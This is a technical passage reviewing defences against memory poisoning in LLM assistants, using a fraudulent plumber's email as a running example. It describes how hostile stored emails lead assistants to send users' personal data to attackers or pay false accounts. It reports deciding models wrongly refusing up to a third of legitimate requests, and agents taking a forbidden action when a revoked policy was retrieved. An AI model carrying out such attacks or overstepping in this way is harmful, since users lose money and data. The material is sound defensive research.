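The proof is by induction on the number of steps. At the start, no value has reached a tool, so the condition holds. After that, a value can enter a sensitive call in only three ways: the model writes out something the user typed, writes out something the user has confirmed for that tool, or passes a handle, which always triggers a confirmation request. Storing more untrusted text does not add another way. Since no step can break the condition, it holds after any number of steps.

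A second theorem, Reasoning Integrity, covers how the model chooses actions. It compares two runs with the same user input and the same random choices by the model, but different untrusted text. If the screen shows the same prompts and previews in both runs, and the user makes the same decisions, the protected model also behaves identically. Hostile text can therefore affect the assistant only through something the user saw. Jiang and colleagues checked the central single-user parts of both proofs in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They proved the rules for sharing memories between users only on paper.

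Both theorems assume that labels follow the source of the text, that stored entries never change, and that the screen shows exactly what the tool will receive. Action Integrity also assumes that the user accepts a value only if she means to authorise it for that tool. If she clicks "Yes" to a false account number out of habit, the theorem guarantees only that the number was on her screen.

The assumption is weakest when the user approves many values at once. PerMIT can put a batch of values on successive pages, and she has to accept all of them or none. Jiang and colleagues concede that showing every item doesn't mean that the user reviews them all, and they recommend small pages. A single bad item also forces a careful user to reject the whole batch, which gives her a reason to accept the bad item.

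She may also not realise that an approval covers a value and a tool, with no limit on the amount, purpose or date. Suppose she confirms the plumber's new account for the £180 bill and had once typed "5000" while asking about a new kitchen. PerMIT's rules would allow a £5,000 payment to that account without another confirmation, because she typed one value and confirmed the other. The protected model would have to make a strange mistake, or act on a misleading text she had confirmed for reasoning, but Action Integrity doesn't rule out the payment.

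TMA-NM ties the approval to a single action instead. Its program issues a token for one combination of tool, value and amount, with a timestamp and a number used only once. The token is void if anything changes between the user's approval and the payment, and it can't authorise a second payment. The user must confirm every bill, which seems reasonable for a plumber she pays twice a year. For a weekly payment, a system could keep the recipient's account confirmed up to a fixed amount.

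### PerMIT's tests, with and without refusals

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on the email assistant from *Trojan Hippo*, a study of attacks that lie dormant in memory. They placed a hostile email in memory as untrusted text, then started a later session on a topic meant to trigger it. They also tried to pass the attacker's address from the reader to the email tool themselves, so that the result didn't depend on the attack fooling the model. They counted an attack as successful if the program ran a call containing that address.

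The confirmation decisions came from a rule that accepts everything, an idealised user who is always right, or a language model; no people took part. The table gives the range across Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4. The third column is the average score on seven groups of ordinary memory tasks.

| Who decides | Attack success | Ordinary tasks | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
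| Nobody, every request accepted | 0–10% | 89–97% | None |
| Idealised user | 0% | 89–97% | 0% |
| The assistant's own model | 0% | 83–93% | 9–14% |
| Qwen 3.5, 2B version | 0% | 78–87% | 17–26% |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B version | 0% | 71–84% | 8–32% |

Even in the first row, where the program accepted every request, attacks succeeded in at most 10% of cases. On Kimi K2.5, an undefended memory that searched stored chunks of text let through 80% of attacks, while PerMIT with automatic acceptance let through 10%. The two set-ups search memory differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but hiding the text from the protected model seems to account for most of the reduction. Some attacks never reached the decision, because the reader returned a clean value or didn't follow the hostile text.

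For the same reason, the zeros in the other rows don't show that the deciders are good at spotting fraud. On two of the four models, no attacks were left for them to stop. Jiang and colleagues report 20 attacks per set-up for one of the comparison defences. If PerMIT's runs were the same size, a decider had two attacks to catch on each of the other two models. Zero successes in 20 attacks is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%.

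Letting a language model decide spares the user some questions, but the model has to read text that the attacker wrote. Jiang and colleagues did not test attackers who tune their wording against the deciding model. The model can also refuse legitimate requests. In the tests with Kimi K2.5, the larger Qwen model refused 37 of 115 such requests, and the average score on ordinary tasks fell from 91% to 71%. In the plumber's case, neither model can determine who owns the account.

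### Promotion into typed fields

A program can also admit outside facts to trusted memory without asking anyone, if it restricts their form. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, include this in a defence against attacks that persist in an agent's files. They describe the danger as three events in a fixed order:

tainted write → later read into the model's context → high-risk action

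Their defence is designed to break the sequence at several points. It stops tainted text from returning to the model's context after the agent has stored it, and it seals the configuration files that load automatically. When the agent can't avoid reading outside text, the defence limits the high-risk actions the agent can take afterwards. It also uses typed promotion, which keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory. Zha and Wang report that the whole defence blocked every attack sequence they had demonstrated on three agent frameworks and left ordinary work intact. That result covers all the parts together, so it doesn't show how much typed promotion contributes.

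To apply this idea to the plumber's email, a developer could define fields for a date and time, a phone number and an account number, and have the program reject anything in the wrong format. The program would accept "Thursday, 9:00" as a date and time, but it would reject a sentence telling the assistant to pay the bill at once, keeping that sentence out of trusted memory.

Typed fields can keep instructions out, but they can't detect false values. A fraudster's account number has the same format as a genuine one, so ten emails with the same false number would all pass the format check. If promotion then gave the number a high-integrity label, the action gate would allow the payment, and the user would be worse off than if the number had stayed in the low-integrity tier. It is safer to let typed promotion admit values for harmless uses, such as showing an appointment, and to keep asking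 the user before the assistant uses an account number.

### Agreement between independent sources

If enough independent, trusted sources confirm the value (two by default), TMA-NM allows the action without asking the user. Sources count as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, belong to separate administrative domains and don't draw on the same underlying data. Louck's example is a company's own supplier register and a confirmation from the bank. Emails and web pages never count, so an attacker can't meet the requirement by sending the same account number from ten addresses.

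An attacker who has taken over trusted sources is more dangerous. Louck tested this attack on three models by having compromised sources confirm a false value. The table gives the attack success rate for a program that only counts sources and for one that also checks whether the sources share a domain.

| Compromised sources | Confirmations required | Simple count | Count with domain check |
|---|---|---|---|
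| One | Two | 0% | 0% |
| Two, same domain | Two | 67% | 0% |
| Two, independent | Two | 67% | 67% |
| Two, independent | Three | 0% | 0% |

The domain check helps only if the developer has recorded the connections correctly. Two services with different names may buy their data from the same supplier, and Louck names such hidden dependencies as the remaining risk. Requiring more confirmations protects against more compromised sources, but it also makes the condition harder to meet. In a separate test with one to four sources, the program acted on its own when at least the required number of sources was available, and otherwise asked the user.

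Louck leaves to future work the question of how often two independent sources exist in practice. A company may have a supplier register and a banking service for checking payees, but a householder with one plumber probably has neither in a form her assistant can query. If so, the assistant would ask her to confirm nearly every time.

PerMIT has a different form of corroboration, for memories that many users share. In the main set-up, an entry becomes community-confirmed after ten different users have accepted it for the same tool, and each identity counts once. A valid rejection freezes the entry and sends it to a panel of up to 31 later users, of whom 20 have to accept it. The limit on the chance that a poisoned entry gets through in one attempt has two parts:

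chance ≤ (1 − q)^(N − f) + chance that the panel wrongly clears the entry

N is the number of acceptances required, f is the number of identities the attacker controls, and q is the lowest chance that an honest user spots the poison. With N = 10, f = 2 and q = 0.6, the first part is 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. The panel adds about 0.83%, so the limit is roughly 0.9%. Raising N shrinks only the first part, which is already the smaller of the two.

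The result depends heavily on q, and Jiang and colleagues assumed its value instead of measuring it. If nobody can recognise a false entry, q is zero and the formula gives no protection, as they acknowledge. This could well happen with a bank account, because neither the user nor a stranger can tell whether it belongs to her plumber.

Corroboration, such as a bank's record, is evidence that the account belongs to the plumber, while the user's confirmation shows that she wants to pay it. For a large payment, the program should look for both and include the result of any check in the prompt. Louck recommends two sources for routine actions that can be undone, more for large or irreversible ones, and the user's approval of the exact action for the riskiest.

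### How often the user has to answer

Every prompt takes some of the user's attention. Zhong and colleagues worry that people who are asked constantly may approve without reading, and this applies to memory too. If one request in 500 involves a fraudulent value, a user who accepts everything is right 499 times out of 500, so her experience gives her little reason to read the next prompt.

In PerMIT's tests with deciding models, the program made between 98 and 125 confirmation requests per 120 ordinary checks, or about one per check. The checks were meant to exercise memory, so the rate in everyday use could be quite different. In a simulation with 120 users and 122 shared entries, sharing reduced the number of approvals each user had to give by 2.36 on average, or 38%, because others had already confirmed some of the entries.

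Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, studied how often an assistant asks the user to confirm, though within single sessions and not for long-term memory. Their baseline assistant asks before every consequential action. Adding integrity and confidentiality labels, so that it asked only when an action would break a rule, cut the requests on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the share of tasks completed. Their system, Prudentia, builds on Fides and tells the model the rules so that it can plan actions that don't break them. This cut the requests by a factor of up to 1.9. With no requests allowed, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than Fides.

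Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list, where each item needs a consequential tool. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions separately.

That single answer covers much more. If the user endorses the plumber's email so that the assistant can arrange her week around his visit, the account number in the same email also becomes trusted. PerMIT would ask about the account number separately. Endorsing a whole text is reasonable for a list of harmless errands, but before a payment the assistant should ask the user about the exact value.

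These counts probably understate how many prompts a user would see. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user would approve every request, and they counted prompts only in tasks that the assistant completed. In most failed runs, the assistant kept attempting actions that broke the rules, and a real user would have seen a prompt for each attempt until she gave up.

PerMIT has a similar problem with refusals. Once the user accepts a value for a tool, the program can reuse the confirmed copy without asking again. It keeps no such record of a refusal, so it asks again the next time the value would be used. Jiang and colleagues set no limit on these repeated requests, so a user who rightly rejects the false account number could be asked about it with every bill, and accepting it once by mistake would end the questions. They suggest limiting how often the program may repeat a request, but this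 would mean changing the formal model and extending the proofs.

None of these experiments measured how people respond to the prompts. Jiang and colleagues used idealised decisions and language models, and they say measuring human effort needs a separate study. Kolluri and colleagues assumed approval, and Louck recorded when TMA-NM would prompt users but not how they would answer. So the results don't show how often people accept a false memory, or whether the longer prompt for the plumber's payment works better than "Proceed?". A fair test would have to hide a few false values among weeks of ordinary requests, because people who know they are looking for fraud will read every prompt.

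## Expiry, revocation and deletion

Suppose the user chooses "Don't pay yet", rings the plumber on his old number and learns that he never changed banks. The false account number is still in memory, along with any summaries that repeat it, and she needs a way to withdraw them all. Nobody will check most low-integrity entries this way, so a developer may also want them to expire after a while.

### Limiting an entry's life

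The simplest limit is a fixed expiry date. The program saves the date with the entry and stops retrieving it after that date. A retrieval cap limits how many times the program may put the same entry into the context window. With trust decay, the program lowers an entry's trust score as the entry ages and leaves the entry out once the score falls below a threshold.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers mostly on agent security, sketches a memory record with fields for an expiry date and a cap on the number of times it can be retrieved. The sample entry expires after a year, and its cap is blank. Other fields can quarantine an entry or keep it out of later sessions. The paper presents the record only as an illustration, not as a design tested in production. Enforcing a cap requires a count of retrievals, which is easy to keep. A memory system called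 A-MEM already stores this count for each note, according to *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory poisoning and repair.

Choosing a useful cap on retrievals is harder. A similarity search often returns entries that the user doesn't need, so her questions about the boiler could use up all the retrievals allowed for her plumber's new phone number before she wants to ring him. A hostile entry may need only one retrieval to do damage.

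The decay rule comes from *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, which appeared in January 2026. Each entry gets a trust score between 0 and 1 when the program stores it. At retrieval, the program reduces that score according to the entry's age, excludes the entry if the result is below a threshold, and ranks the remaining entries by similarity and trust. The paper describes the reduction only in words, with no formula or rate. One common choice is to halve the score at regular intervals:

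effective trust = starting trust × 0.5^(age / half-life)

For example, if the threshold is 0.3, an entry with a starting trust of 0.6 and a half-life of 30 days reaches it after 30 days (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), and the program excludes the entry from then on. With a starting trust of 1.0, the entry would last about 52 days. If all low-integrity entries start with the same score, the threshold works exactly like an expiry date, and decay has a further effect only if the score also affects ranking.

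The paper's experiments hardly tested decay. In one run, the write filter left the memory empty. In the other, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, the filter accepted 82 of 151 candidate entries and gave each a trust score of 1.0, although 54 of the 82 were malicious. A simulated retrieval with a threshold of 0.5 excluded none of them, so they had evidently not aged enough for decay to matter. Even with more time, decay could not have separated the malicious entries from the 28 harmless ones, because entries with the same starting score and age cross the threshold together.

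### What a shorter life achieves

Expiry is meant to stop dormant attacks, such as the planted entries that still worked after 100 sessions. How much it helps depends on how soon the assistant would use the entry. Suppose the user pays the plumber twice a year on average, at random times. The chance that she pays him within 30 days of a false account number being stored is 1 − e^(−2 × 30/365), or about 15%. With a 30-day limit, the false number would therefore expire before her next payment about 85% of the time.

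Expiry doesn't stop the assistant from using a false entry the next day, and a fraudster who knows when a bill is due can send the email just before. Expiry also removes true facts at the same rate. If she rings the plumber as rarely as she pays him, his genuine new phone number will be gone about 85% of the time when she needs it. The fraudster has an advantage because he can resend his email every month, while an honest plumber probably announces a new number once.

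Expiry works best for facts that go out of date anyway. The plumber's appointment can expire on Thursday evening without causing problems. A phone number has no set end date, so it makes more sense to keep it and rely on the limits on its use.

A developer should also limit decay to low-integrity entries. If trust in the user's own statements decayed too, the system could drop the account number she typed in November from memory while still using last week's email.

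### A summary written on day 29

Suppose an email entry expires after 30 days, and on day 29 the assistant includes it in a summary of household notes. If the summary gets its own 30 days, the account number stays in memory until day 59. Another summary on day 58 would keep it until day 88, and regular summaries could keep it indefinitely. Decay has the same problem, because a new summary would start at 0.6 even though the entry's trust, in the example above, has fallen to about 0.31 by day 29.

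The program can prevent this by passing on the date together with the integrity label:

expiry date of a new entry = the earliest expiry date among its parents

If scores decay over time, the summary has to inherit the original entry's age and starting score. High-integrity parents have no expiry date, so they don't affect when the summary expires. But a note that merges the plumber's email with the electrician's number will expire as a whole, which is another reason to summarise high-integrity and low-integrity entries separately.

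A retrieval cap is harder to pass on to summaries. If an entry with three retrievals left goes into two summaries, and each inherits three, its content could enter the context window six more times through the summaries alone. To enforce the cap, the original and all its copies would have to share one counter.

Yang and colleagues track this kind of copying in their memory benchmark. For each later session that retrieves hostile content, they record whether the content came from an entry written during the attack, from a later entry that repeats it, or from both. Expiring only the original entries would leave the later copies available.

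### Revoking everything derived from a bad entry

Once the user knows that the account number is false, she shouldn't have to wait for it to expire. Revocation withdraws an entry together with everything derived from it. Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *ClawMMU*, a design for protecting agent memory published in October 2026, propose using counters:

1. Every piece of memory has a revocation counter that starts at 0.
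2. When the assistant derives a new entry, the program copies the current counters of all its direct and indirect sources into the new entry's label.
3. When the user revokes or corrects a source, the program adds 1 to that source's counter.
4. When the program retrieves the derived entry, and again before a tool call uses a value from it, the program compares the copied counters with the current ones. If any current counter is higher, the entry is no longer valid.

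If the user revokes the false email, its counter goes from 0 to 1. A note based on the email and a later summary of that note still have the old value 0 in their labels, so both fail the comparison. Her own note of the old account stays valid because it doesn't list the email as a source.

With this method, the program doesn't have to find every copy at the moment of revocation. Copies may be in caches, search indexes or checkpoints (saved states of the agent that a program can restore after a fault). Suppose the program saves a checkpoint on Monday, the user revokes the email on Tuesday, and the program restores Monday's checkpoint on Wednesday. The false note returns with a 0 in its label, but ClawMMU keeps the current counters outside the checkpoints, so the email's counter is still 1 and the note is still invalid.

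Hu and colleagues describe putting an invalid summary through the same labelling step as new outside content. This removes any authority the summary had, but the model may still be able to read it. The check on tool calls would stop the payment, but the assistant could still read out a revoked phone number. To protect answers as well, a program should leave invalid entries out of the context window.

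ClawMMU has no test results, because Hu and colleagues have not yet implemented it. They plan to measure attack success, the delay the checks cause and how often the user has to approve an action. They leave open what to do about actions taken before a revocation.

### Repairing summaries

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe *MemTX*, a related system that does have test results. As soon as someone revokes an entry, MemTX follows the recorded derivation links, revokes the beliefs that depend on the entry, and quarantines summaries until the agent can rebuild them from the remaining sources. It also looks for tool calls that relied on the entry. If a call is reversible, MemTX logs that someone needs to undo it; if not, it records the damage as permanent. In the plumber example, the agent could rebuild the household summary without the false account, while MemTX would log a payment already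 made as a loss.

Li and colleagues checked about 5.5 million states of a reduced version of the system and found none in which a revocation missed a recorded descendant. In their 90 test cases, task success fell by about 11 percentage points when they stopped revocations from extending to descendants. They wrote the cases themselves to cover the faults that MemTX addresses, so the drop may be a different size in other assistants.

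Rebuilding beliefs was less reliable than withdrawing them. In two of the hardest scripted cases, MemTX withdrew everything it should have, but the agent did not reconstruct the correct belief within the allowed steps. MemTX also can't repair a derivation that nobody recorded. In one group of tests, agents copied private text into a shared summary without declaring its source, and all five models failed every case, both with MemTX and with the eight systems compared with it. The program should therefore record an entry's sources itself instead of asking the model to declare them.

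### Enforcing a revocation at retrieval

A revocation mark has no effect if the program ignores it during retrieval. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems with outdated company policies and their replacements. One outdated policy let a single reviewer approve a software release. By default, Graphiti returned entries marked as revoked, and Mem0 did so when the testers switched off its usual filter. In both cases, the revoked policy ranked above its replacement, and agents took the forbidden action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.

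Filtering out revoked entries cut this to 0 of 1,620. Telling the model to disregard outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which policy was outdated. Another system, Zep, recorded some revocations but didn't show them to the application, so developers could not filter out the revoked entries.

For such cases, Shen and colleagues built a guard that compares the retrieved facts and withholds the older of two that conflict. This works when a company has replaced its own policy, but it would be dangerous for the plumber's account, because the fraudster's email is newer than the number the user typed. The guard would withhold the genuine account and keep the false one. The program should therefore never withdraw a high-integrity entry because of a low-integrity one. MemTX has a similar rule for conflicting entries, where a source with less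 authority normally can't replace one with more.

### Deletion markers and the audit record

If the program erases a false entry, nobody can later check what it affected. A deletion marker avoids this by keeping the record but hiding it from retrieval. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, gives each record a field for its deletion date, and retrieval skips any record with a date in that field. *memorywire* also logs each retrieval. The user could use such a log to find which sessions received the false account number before she revoked it, and therefore which payments to check.

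But the hidden record may contain something she wants erased, such as a diagnosis. The program could delete the text and keep only its hash for the audit, in line with Chen and colleagues' proposal to log hashes instead of raw content. A plain hash protects short values poorly, because a computer can quickly try every possibility, such as all 100 million eight-digit account numbers. A keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key, prevents this as long as the key is stored elsewhere.

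*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) uses a keyed hash to stop deleted information from returning. The program checks each new entry against the hash of the deleted value and refuses an exact match. It doesn't recognise the value if the spacing or wording has changed, and it can't remove copies already in memory.

### Why deletion can't be shown to be complete

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that one memory can leave traces in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, shared stores and audit records. Saleh and colleagues stored an invented secret, built a summary from the stored records and then deleted the original record. A single question recovered the secret from a small Qwen model in about two thirds of cases, and never from a matched assistant that hadn't seen it. The summary repeated the secret word for word, so the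 test measured how often the model revealed a copy that was certain to exist.

In another test, only the parts of the secret remained, in separate records, with a public rule for joining them. Three models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. When the program removed or rebuilt every summary that listed the deleted record as a source, recovery fell to zero in the tested settings. But the benchmark's list of sources was complete, and Saleh and colleagues don't claim that the method would erase information whose origin nobody had recorded.

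Finding everything to delete is also a bottleneck in *MemCut* (2026), a benchmark with 456 secrets that users ask an assistant to forget. It compares what a model recovers through ordinary retrieval with what it recovers when given every surviving entry traced to the secret. The comparison is useful because an assistant may fail to answer a question about a deleted fact only because the search missed a surviving copy that might turn up in response to another question.

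Untrusted content can influence a memory without leaving any text to search for. In an earlier example, a hostile email led the model to leave "once I've rung him to check" out of a note. Deleting the email doesn't restore the missing condition, and searching for the email's wording wouldn't reveal the omission. The user could restore a copy of the whole memory from before the email arrived, but she would lose everything the assistant has stored since, and any money already sent to the false account would still be gone.

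## Refusing and labelling compared by experiment

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested the refusal rule and a low-integrity tier on one simulated email assistant, measuring how many attacks each stopped and how many ordinary tasks the assistant could still complete under each. It reports the same research as *Trojan Hippo* by Piet and colleagues, the study that supplied the refusal rule.

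On average, labelling did no better than refusal. But the version of labelling tested also stopped the assistant from sending anything once it had read the inbox, a restriction that refusal didn't have. The averages therefore reflect both this restriction and the way memories were stored.

### How the experiment worked

The assistant could read, search, send, reply to and forward email. Das and colleagues gave it four kinds of memory, one at a time. Explicit memory is the list of notes described earlier. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) searches for the eight closest chunks of past conversation. Mem0 reconciles each new fact with those it already holds and adds the ten closest matches to the context window. Context memory keeps the conversation history in the context window and drops the oldest text when the window is full.

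The assistant ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5-mini. In each attack, it read one hostile email and then went through 100 harmless sessions before the user raised a sensitive topic (finance, health, law, tax or identity). The attack succeeded if the assistant emailed all the personal information in the user's message to the attacker.

A program refined the hostile email separately for each topic, memory and defence. In each round, a language model wrote eight variants, the program tried each one on the assistant, and another model scored the results and suggested improvements. The search stopped at a perfect score or after 40 rounds. Das and colleagues then tried the best email on four new cases with different personal details. Both policies therefore faced emails tuned to get past them, which is a harder test than reusing emails written for an undefended assistant.

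The number of runs behind each result is unclear. According to the paper, each attack success rate averages 60 runs (four cases, three random seeds and five topics). But every rate is a multiple of 5%, and every rate for a single topic is a multiple of 25%, as if there were only 20 runs, four per topic. If so, a rate of 5% means one successful attack, and the true rate could be from about 1% to 24%.

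The order of the harmless sessions also affected the results. When Das and colleagues shuffled the sessions 20 times, the success rate against the undefended assistant had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points with RAG and 33 with context. A small difference between two undefended memories could therefore be due to session order.

### What the two policies did

Under refusal, the system stored no more memories in a session once the assistant had read or searched the inbox. Under labelling, it stored everything but used the session-wide label and gate described earlier. The gate blocked sending, replying and forwarding once the assistant had read the inbox or retrieved a tainted entry.

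This was a crude form of labelling. It did not filter out tainted entries by default, label entries individually or require confirmation when an entry was used.

The paper uses the name "No-untrusted-write" for refusal in the main text and "No-untrusted-tools" in parts of the appendix. Labelling is called the "Provable policy (IFC)", where IFC stands for information-flow control. T and U stand for tainted and untainted, so anyone who takes them to mean "trusted" and "untrusted" will read the rules backwards.

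### Attack success and average utility

The table shows attack success after 100 harmless sessions. It also shows mean utility, which is the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed when nobody attacked it, averaged with equal weight across seven kinds of task.

| Model and memory | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, refusal | Attacks, labelling | Utility, no defence | Utility, refusal | Utility, labelling |
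|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, explicit | 85% | 0% | 0% | 74% | 54% | 51% |
| Gemini, Mem0 | 80% | 5% | 0% | 94% | 66% | 65% |
| Gemini, RAG | 85% | 5% | 0% | 99% | 71% | 71% |
| Gemini, context | 100% | 0% | 0% | 86% | 57% | 57% |
| GPT-5-mini, explicit | 15% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 51% | 40% |
| GPT-5-mini, Mem0 | 85% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 62% | 54% |
| GPT-5-mini, RAG | 80% | 0% | 0% | 99% | 72% | 71% |
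| GPT-5-mini, context | 60% | 0% | 0% | 84% | 60% | 58% |

Refusing and labelling both stopped nearly every attack, but both greatly reduced the number of tasks completed. With Gemini, their completion rates were within three points of each other for every type of memory. With GPT-5-mini, labelling trailed refusing by one or two points for RAG and context, eight for Mem0 and 11 for explicit memory.

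The zeros for labelling follow from the gate. The two 5% figures for refusal are more surprising, because the rule should have kept the hostile email out of memory. One figure is for an identity attack on Mem0, and the other is for a finance attack on RAG.

Labelling's five-point lead over refusal may come from its rule about live email and have nothing to do with memory. With Gemini and no defence, an assistant without memory still sent the user's details to the attacker in one health case. It had no stored copy of the hostile email, so it presumably found the original in the inbox during the later session. The same thing may have happened under refusal. Labelling would have stopped it because reading the inbox taints the session.

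*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) describes a clearer case of hostile text returning by another route. It tested Memory Sandbox, a defence that removes the assistant's tool for recalling stored facts. With the defence in place, eight of the nine models leaked nothing in a combined 320 runs. The ninth leaked in all 40 of its runs, though it had leaked in none without the defence. This model had reconstructed the attacker's instruction from a collection of documents it could still search.

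Newer models may resist more of these emails than the two that Das and colleagues tested. Utility losses should change less, because they come mostly from what the rules forbid.

### Which tasks each policy lost

The two policies fail at different things, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the scores for Gemini with RAG, where the averages were the same.

| Task | Example | No defence | Refusal | Labelling |
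|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall something the user said | Her manager's name | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall it after about a million tokens of other text | Her team's time zone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall the assistant's own suggestion | The plant it recommended | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Recall something from a session that read the inbox | The budget for an event | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Reply to an email in words the user supplies | "Sounds good, see you at 4pm" | 100% | 100% | 0% |
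| Reply using a fact from a session that read the inbox | Her usual consulting rate | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Reply using a fact from an earlier clean session | Her study hours | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes.)

Each policy failed completely on two kinds of task, one of which was the same for both. Refusal also failed on recall from sessions that had read the inbox, and labelling also failed on replies that the user had dictated. Each kind of task counts for a seventh of the average, or about 14 points, so these two separate failures cancelled out in the averages.

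Suppose the user opens the plumber's email and says, "Reply that Thursday is fine, and remember that I want him back for the boiler." Under refusal, the assistant sends the reply but doesn't store the remark about the boiler, while under labelling it stores the remark but cannot send the reply. If she later opens another email from him and asks the assistant to answer with her earlier remark, both policies fail, because the assistant either never stored the remark or is blocked from sending the message.

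Labelling scores lower than refusal when the assistant's memory is unreliable. Every undefended assistant could send dictated replies in 100% of cases, so blocking them always lowers labelling's score by the full 14 points. Labelling preserves recall, but this adds less to the score if the assistant often fails to recall facts anyway. With explicit memory, GPT-5-mini recalled facts from inbox sessions in only 50% of cases under labelling, compared with 15% under refusal. This 35-point gain on one kind of task was too small to offset the 100-point loss on another. The rest of the 11-point gap came from small differences in other tasks, some of which may be chance.

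### What the harmonic mean adds

Das and colleagues also report the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores more heavily than the ordinary average does. For seven scores, it is

harmonic mean = 7 / (1/score₁ + 1/score₂ + … + 1/score₇)

For example, if an assistant scores 100 on six kinds of task and 25 on the seventh, its ordinary average is about 89 and its harmonic mean is 70. If any score is zero, the harmonic mean counts as zero.

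Refusal and labelling both have a harmonic mean of zero on all four memories and both models, because each scores zero on at least one kind of task. The zero shows that some tasks never work, which an average of 71% doesn't show. But since both policies score zero, a developer can't use the harmonic mean to choose between them. Gemini's undefended context memory also scores zero, even though it does everything perfectly except recall facts that have dropped out of the window.

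### A result that doesn't fit the rules

In the last row of the task table, labelling had no effect on the score with any of the four memories, on either model. This is puzzling because Das and colleagues define this kind of task as reading the inbox, then sending a reply that combines the email with a fact from an earlier session. Reading the inbox taints the session, so labelling should block the task.

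One possible explanation is that the assistant already had the fact in memory and sent the message without opening the inbox first. Without memory, Gemini's score on these tasks fell from 10% to zero under labelling, perhaps because the assistant had to search the inbox for the missing fact. This result fits the explanation, but the drop is only about two tasks, too few to settle the question.

The comparison depends on the answer. If labelling had failed all of these tasks, its average for Gemini with RAG would have dropped from 71% to 56%, well below the average for refusal. A developer who expects many such replies should test them before relying on the published average.

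### Facts from emails are barely tested

The low-integrity tier is mainly for storing outside facts, such as the plumber's new phone number. The seven kinds of task seem to test something else, judging by another defence in the same experiment.

That defence, called User-prompt-only, stores the user's messages and discards everything else, including the assistant's replies and tool results. With Gemini and RAG, it scored 100% on both kinds of task that need facts from inbox sessions, so those facts must have been in the user's own messages. The paper's examples are consistent with this, including "Remind me what budget I said we had for this event."

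So the worst losses from refusing in this benchmark were things the user said after the assistant had opened her mail, like the remark about the boiler. A program can avoid these losses without keeping any untrusted text if it refuses memories based on the source of each message rather than on what else happened in the session.

With Gemini and RAG, the user-prompt-only defence scored 89% on average, compared with 71% for both refusal and labelling, and 5% of attacks succeeded against it. With GPT-5-mini and RAG, it averaged 84% and no attack succeeded. Its main drawback was a lower score on the assistant's own suggestions, which fell from 95% to 25% with Gemini and from 100% to zero with GPT-5-mini. Das and colleagues didn't apply this defence to explicit memory, because there the model writes the notes itself and a hostile email could influence them.

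For assistants like this one, saving only the user's messages looks better than the refusal rule unless people often need to recall the assistant's suggestions. That approach would still lose the plumber's phone number. To test the low-integrity tier, a benchmark needs tasks whose answers appeared only in an email or on a web page, and this benchmark appears to have none.

### Which users gain from each policy

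Das and colleagues define three deployment profiles, each weighting the seven kinds of task differently, because equal weights wouldn't match any particular user's mix of tasks. The recall-focused profile gives 45% of the weight to recalling distant facts and little to email. The balanced profile describes a personal assistant that also handles mail. The email-heavy profile gives more weight to reading and answering messages, although recalling distant facts still accounts for 30%.

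Applying these weights to Gemini's scores with RAG gives the following utilities:

| Profile | No defence | Refusal | Labelling | User's messages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall-focused | 98.9% | 91.1% | 90.1% | 86.5% |
| Balanced | 99.2% | 81.6% | 83.6% | 94.0% |
| Email-heavy | 98.7% | 72.3% | 72.3% | 89.5% |

Das and colleagues name refusal with RAG as the best combination for the recall-focused profile and User-prompt-only with RAG as the best for the other two. The choice for the recall-focused profile is close. Refusal completed one more task in a hundred than labelling did, but one attack in 20 succeeded against it.

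For Gemini with RAG, the difference between refusal and labelling depends on only two kinds of task:

labelling's lead in points = 100 × (share of tasks that recall something from an inbox session − share of tasks that send a dictated reply)

These shares are 4% and 5% in the recall-focused profile, 10% and 8% in the balanced one, and 15% each in the email-heavy one. Labelling therefore trails by one point in the first profile, leads by two in the second and ties in the third. With Gemini's explicit memory, which recalls facts from inbox sessions only 80% of the time, labelling would break even only if the first share were a quarter larger than the second.

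Refusal therefore suits someone who dictates replies all day and rarely returns to what she said while reading her mail. Labelling suits someone who reads her mail with the assistant, mentions plans along the way and later asks about them, but sends her own messages. An assistant that can't send email loses nothing under labelling, but the gate has nothing to block, and a false memory can still affect the assistant's answers.

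Das and colleagues make clear that they invented the profiles, so leads of one or two points are too small to base a decision on. They looked for real data to set the weights and found no public record of how people use email assistants with memory. They considered combining the question types in the LongMemEval benchmark with a finding that about 38% of office emails get a reply. They rejected this because researchers had chosen the benchmark's questions to cover different abilities, and because answering your own mail is different from giving tasks to an assistant. A developer with access to usage logs could replace the weights with real counts.

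The unexplained result also affects this comparison. If labelling failed on every reply that uses a fact from a clean session, it would score below refusal by 7 points in the recall-focused profile, 12 in the balanced one and 13 in the email-heavy one.

### The missing comparison

To test whether storing untrusted memories is worthwhile, an experiment must change only the storage rule. Das and colleagues also changed the rule for sending. Their labelled assistant kept tainted memories but could not send after reading the inbox, while their refusing assistant dropped those memories but could send without restriction.

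The table lists the possible combinations for Gemini with RAG. Two of the averages come from the experiment. The two estimates assume that each rule affects the same tasks as before, including the unexplained ones.

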